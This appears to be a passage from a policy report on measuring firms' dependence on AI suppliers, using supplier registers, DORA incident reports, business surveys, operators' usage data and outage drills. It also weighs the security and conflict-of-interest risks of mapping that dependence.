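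The most detailed public figures come from British surveys that the FSB cites. Third parties implemented 33 per cent of AI uses in UK financial services in 2024, up from 17 per cent in 2022. When firms named their main suppliers of models, the top three accounted for 44 per cent of mentions, up from 18 per cent. This suggests growing concentration, but a mention by a large bank counts the same as one by a small broker. Firms rated only about 16 per cent of the third-party uses as highly important, so the dependence may have been shallow at the time. AI has advanced rapidly in the two years since, so these figures are a poor guide to the present.

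Firms also describe identical arrangements differently. When two banks buy a model and adjust it, one may report it as a third-party model and the other as an internal one. If ten banks adjusted the same purchased model and five reported it as internal, a survey would show that half the banks depend on an outside model, when all ten do.

Other proxies, such as patent counts, can be misleading about dependence. The FSB notes that the largest US banks applied for over 1,400 AI patents in ten years, which is evidence of adoption. But a bank that invents its own methods may need operators less than one that has no patents and buys all its AI.

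### Incident records

An outage shows what fails when a system is unavailable, so records of past incidents can reveal dependence that nobody reported. DORA requires financial firms to report major technology incidents. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026) gives a 2025 total of 3,383, an average of 0.18 per firm, which implies that the law covers about 19,000 firms.

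Estimates of the share of incidents that come from suppliers vary widely. Chambers' *ESAs publish first annual report on major ICT-related incidents under DORA* puts it at about 29 per cent. For France, the central bank's first deputy governor put it at 60 per cent, according to První zprávy, but that figure includes incidents only indirectly connected to a supplier. EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026) reports about one in five, counting only cyber incidents at euro area banks. The results probably depend partly on how far back along the supply chain investigators look, though France may also have a larger share of incidents that come from suppliers.

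ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* describes the direct effect on clients and transactions as generally limited. That could mean firms had good alternatives, or only that most outages ended before firms needed an alternative.

The records would be more informative if they were analysed alongside the registers, and the law firm Pillsbury reports that the ESAs have signalled they will do this. Suppose 40 banks rated a supplier as easy to replace, and 30 of them lost a critical function for two days when it failed. Supervisors would then know that most of those ratings were wrong. They would still have to find out which incidents involved AI, because the rules cover all kinds of technology.

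Outside finance, the OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents. It compiles the monitor largely from news reports, so incidents that interest journalists are overrepresented. An outage that closed a thousand small firms' help desks for an afternoon might not appear.

### Business surveys and operators' reports

Official business surveys cover far more of the economy than financial registers do. The US Census Bureau's survey is one of the most current sources, with results published every two weeks. But it records only whether a firm uses AI or plans to, not who supplies it, so it can't show which suppliers a firm depends on. The FSB adds that the survey covers the largest financial institutions unevenly. In 2025, the FSB described the survey question as asking about AI used to produce goods or services, whereas the 2026 version covers any business function. This broader wording can raise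 the number of firms counted as using AI even if no firm has changed what it does.

Operators have much more detailed data. Since February 2025, Anthropic has published an Economic Index, which sorts samples of conversations with Claude by the work tasks they resemble and by whether the user hands over the task or works through it with the model. Later editions added breakdowns by country and data on businesses that connect their software to Claude. The reports show what kind of work people use Claude for, which most surveys leave out. A rising share of tasks handed over completely could be an early sign of lost skills.

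Usage data measure reliance rather than dependence. An operator can see that someone asked for a contract in Portuguese, but not that a bilingual colleague at the next desk could have helped. It also sees only the use of its own service, so a translator who uses Claude in the morning and ChatGPT in the afternoon appears as a regular user in both companies' data. Either company might think she needs its service, although she could lose one of them without much trouble.

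Operators could learn more from their own outages. Suppose A stops for six hours, during which the example firm would normally have sent it 300 queries. If the firm sends all 300 when A returns, the staff postponed the work. If it sends none of them, the staff either dropped the work or found another way to do it, and the operator could ask the firm which. Operators already have the records needed for this analysis, but they don't seem to publish any.

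### The missing links

Even with all these sources, a map of the example firm would have gaps:

| Link | Supplier register | Business survey | Operator's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm needs A for client queries | Recorded, with the function | Only that the firm uses AI | Use recorded, need unknown |
| A's operator needs C | Recorded if the function is critical | Missing | A's operator knows |
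| An employee drafts letters with a chatbot on her own phone | Missing | Recorded only if the manager knows | Recorded, but not necessarily under the firm's name |
| A arranges appointments with clients' agents | Missing | Missing | Each operator has its own side |
| A client uses a chatbot to decide whether to hire the firm | Missing | Missing | Recorded, but the purpose may be unclear |

People are less likely to record a link the further it is from a signed contract. The FSB warns that firms often use pre-trained models and free software libraries without a formal contract, and that many depend on chip makers only through the cloud companies whose machines they rent. Other dependences are built into ordinary products. If the firm's accounting package sent documents to A in the background, the manager would have a contract for accounting software but might never learn that it used AI.

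Informal use by staff is especially hard to count. Surveys of employees find more AI use than surveys of businesses. Staff who use AI without telling their employers could contribute to this gap, but it doesn't measure informal use, because large firms use AI more and employ more people, and the surveys ask about different periods. A firm could check its network for connections to AI services, but it would miss employees who use AI on their own phones.

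No register of this kind covers personal use, because households don't keep lists of suppliers. Operators and household surveys can show what people use AI for, but only an experiment such as Zhao and colleagues' shows how they manage without it.

Links between agents may become the largest gap in the data. If a firm's agent arranges appointments with clients' agents, the firm depends on the operators of those agents, with whom it has no contract. Each operator logs only its own side of the exchange, so somebody would have to match the logs to map the link. The Financial Stability Board states that no direct measure of interactions between AI models is available. It was discussing models that trade shares, but models that book meetings also lack such a measure.

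The data also mostly omit the goals behind the use. The DORA register comes closest to recording them because it requires each service to be linked to a business function, but a function such as "customer support" can include several goals. The example firm might use A to answer urgent tax questions and to send birthday greetings. Both uses could fall under the same entry, even though the firm would lose clients only if A stopped answering the tax questions.

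### Testing what firms believe

A firm that rates a supplier as easy to replace is reporting its own belief, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) notes that authorities' measures of how critical AI is tend to rely on such self-assessments. A manager may sincerely overrate the alternative supplier, or she may play down her firm's dependence on the current one to avoid questions from a financial supervisor. Surveying more firms wouldn't help if most of them misjudged their dependence in the same way.

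In an outage drill, the firm observes its dependence on A instead of relying on opinion. It blocks only its own access to A for a day, so A's other customers are unaffected, and records which goals fail and how staff try to reach them. The manager may discover a link that nobody had listed if the accounting package stops working, or some of the informal use if staff turn to their phones. She then corrects the register, for example by changing A's rating for client queries and noting that B couldn't answer them.

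The firm can't switch off C, but it can simulate the effect by blocking A and B at the same time. If it blocked them in separate drills, the one still available would replace the other.

A drill at one firm, like the removal test, doesn't show whether B could take on all of A's customers at once. To find out, a supervisor would have to coordinate drills across firms or check the capacity of the alternatives the firms named. If 1,000 firms' registers listed B as the fallback and B had capacity for only 200 of them, the supervisor could see the problem without switching anything off.

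### Would a map show an attacker where to press?

Hackers could use a list of suppliers ranked by how many goals would fail without them to choose the company whose failure would do the most damage. A government could use it to find which export ban would hurt a rival most, and the June order showed how quickly such a ban can take effect. A better list would be more dangerous, because the entries most useful to a supervisor, such as a little-known supplier that a hundred banks share, would also be the most useful to an attacker.

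Regulators usually collect the details confidentially and publish only totals. According to Katten's *ESAs publish first report on major ICT-related incidents under DORA*, the yearly incident overviews must be anonymous and aggregated. The authorities did publish the names of the 19 critical suppliers, but this gave attackers little new information, since it was already well known that banks use companies such as Microsoft.

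Published totals can reveal confidential information if they cover too few firms. Suppose a small country has two large banks, and its regulator announces that 30 of their critical functions depend on C. A bank that knows 18 of these are its own can work out that its rival has 12. Statistical offices deal with this by withholding or merging totals for small groups. Confidential files can also be stolen, and a thief who got into a central register would have everything at once. Supervisors could reduce the damage by storing suppliers' names apart from the rest of the data.

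Secrecy offers less protection against a state with legal power over an operator or cloud company, because the state may be able to demand the company's customer list. The firms on that list could then know less about their own position than a state that wants to exploit it. A supervisor can partly correct this imbalance by privately telling the example firm that both its operators use C, without revealing anything about other firms. Firms can also map their own dependence. Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l'IA* reports that the European Central Bank recommends that financial institutions map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and plan fallbacks across several providers and regions.

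### Can operators measure dependence on themselves?

Operators have the best data on use, but they also have an interest in what the data show. An operator may want investors to think that customers can't leave and competition authorities to think that they can. It can create either impression without falsifying data. To suggest that customers can leave, for example, it could publish how many also use a rival and omit how many have stored years of records with the operator itself.

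Operators' findings can still be valuable despite this interest. Sharma and colleagues' study of disempowerment among Claude users, for instance, was hardly flattering to Anthropic. But the company that owns the data can decide which questions to study and when to stop publishing, so a regulator that measured dependence only with operators' data would depend on the operators too. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* describes a related worry, that regulators who rely on companies' infrastructure and expertise may give those companies more influence over how the rules work.

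To remedy this, regulators could set the questions in advance and require every operator to answer them in the same form each year. Independent researchers could also run their own analyses on the operators' machines and take away only totals, which would protect users' conversations and prevent the operator from choosing the results.

Regulators could also compare operators' data with customers' registers. Suppose 400 banks list a contract with an operator, and the operator finds accounts with e-mail addresses from 550 banks. The other 150 may have bought the service through a cloud company, or their staff may be using it without permission. Regulators would need both sources to identify those banks, and could then ask them how they got access.
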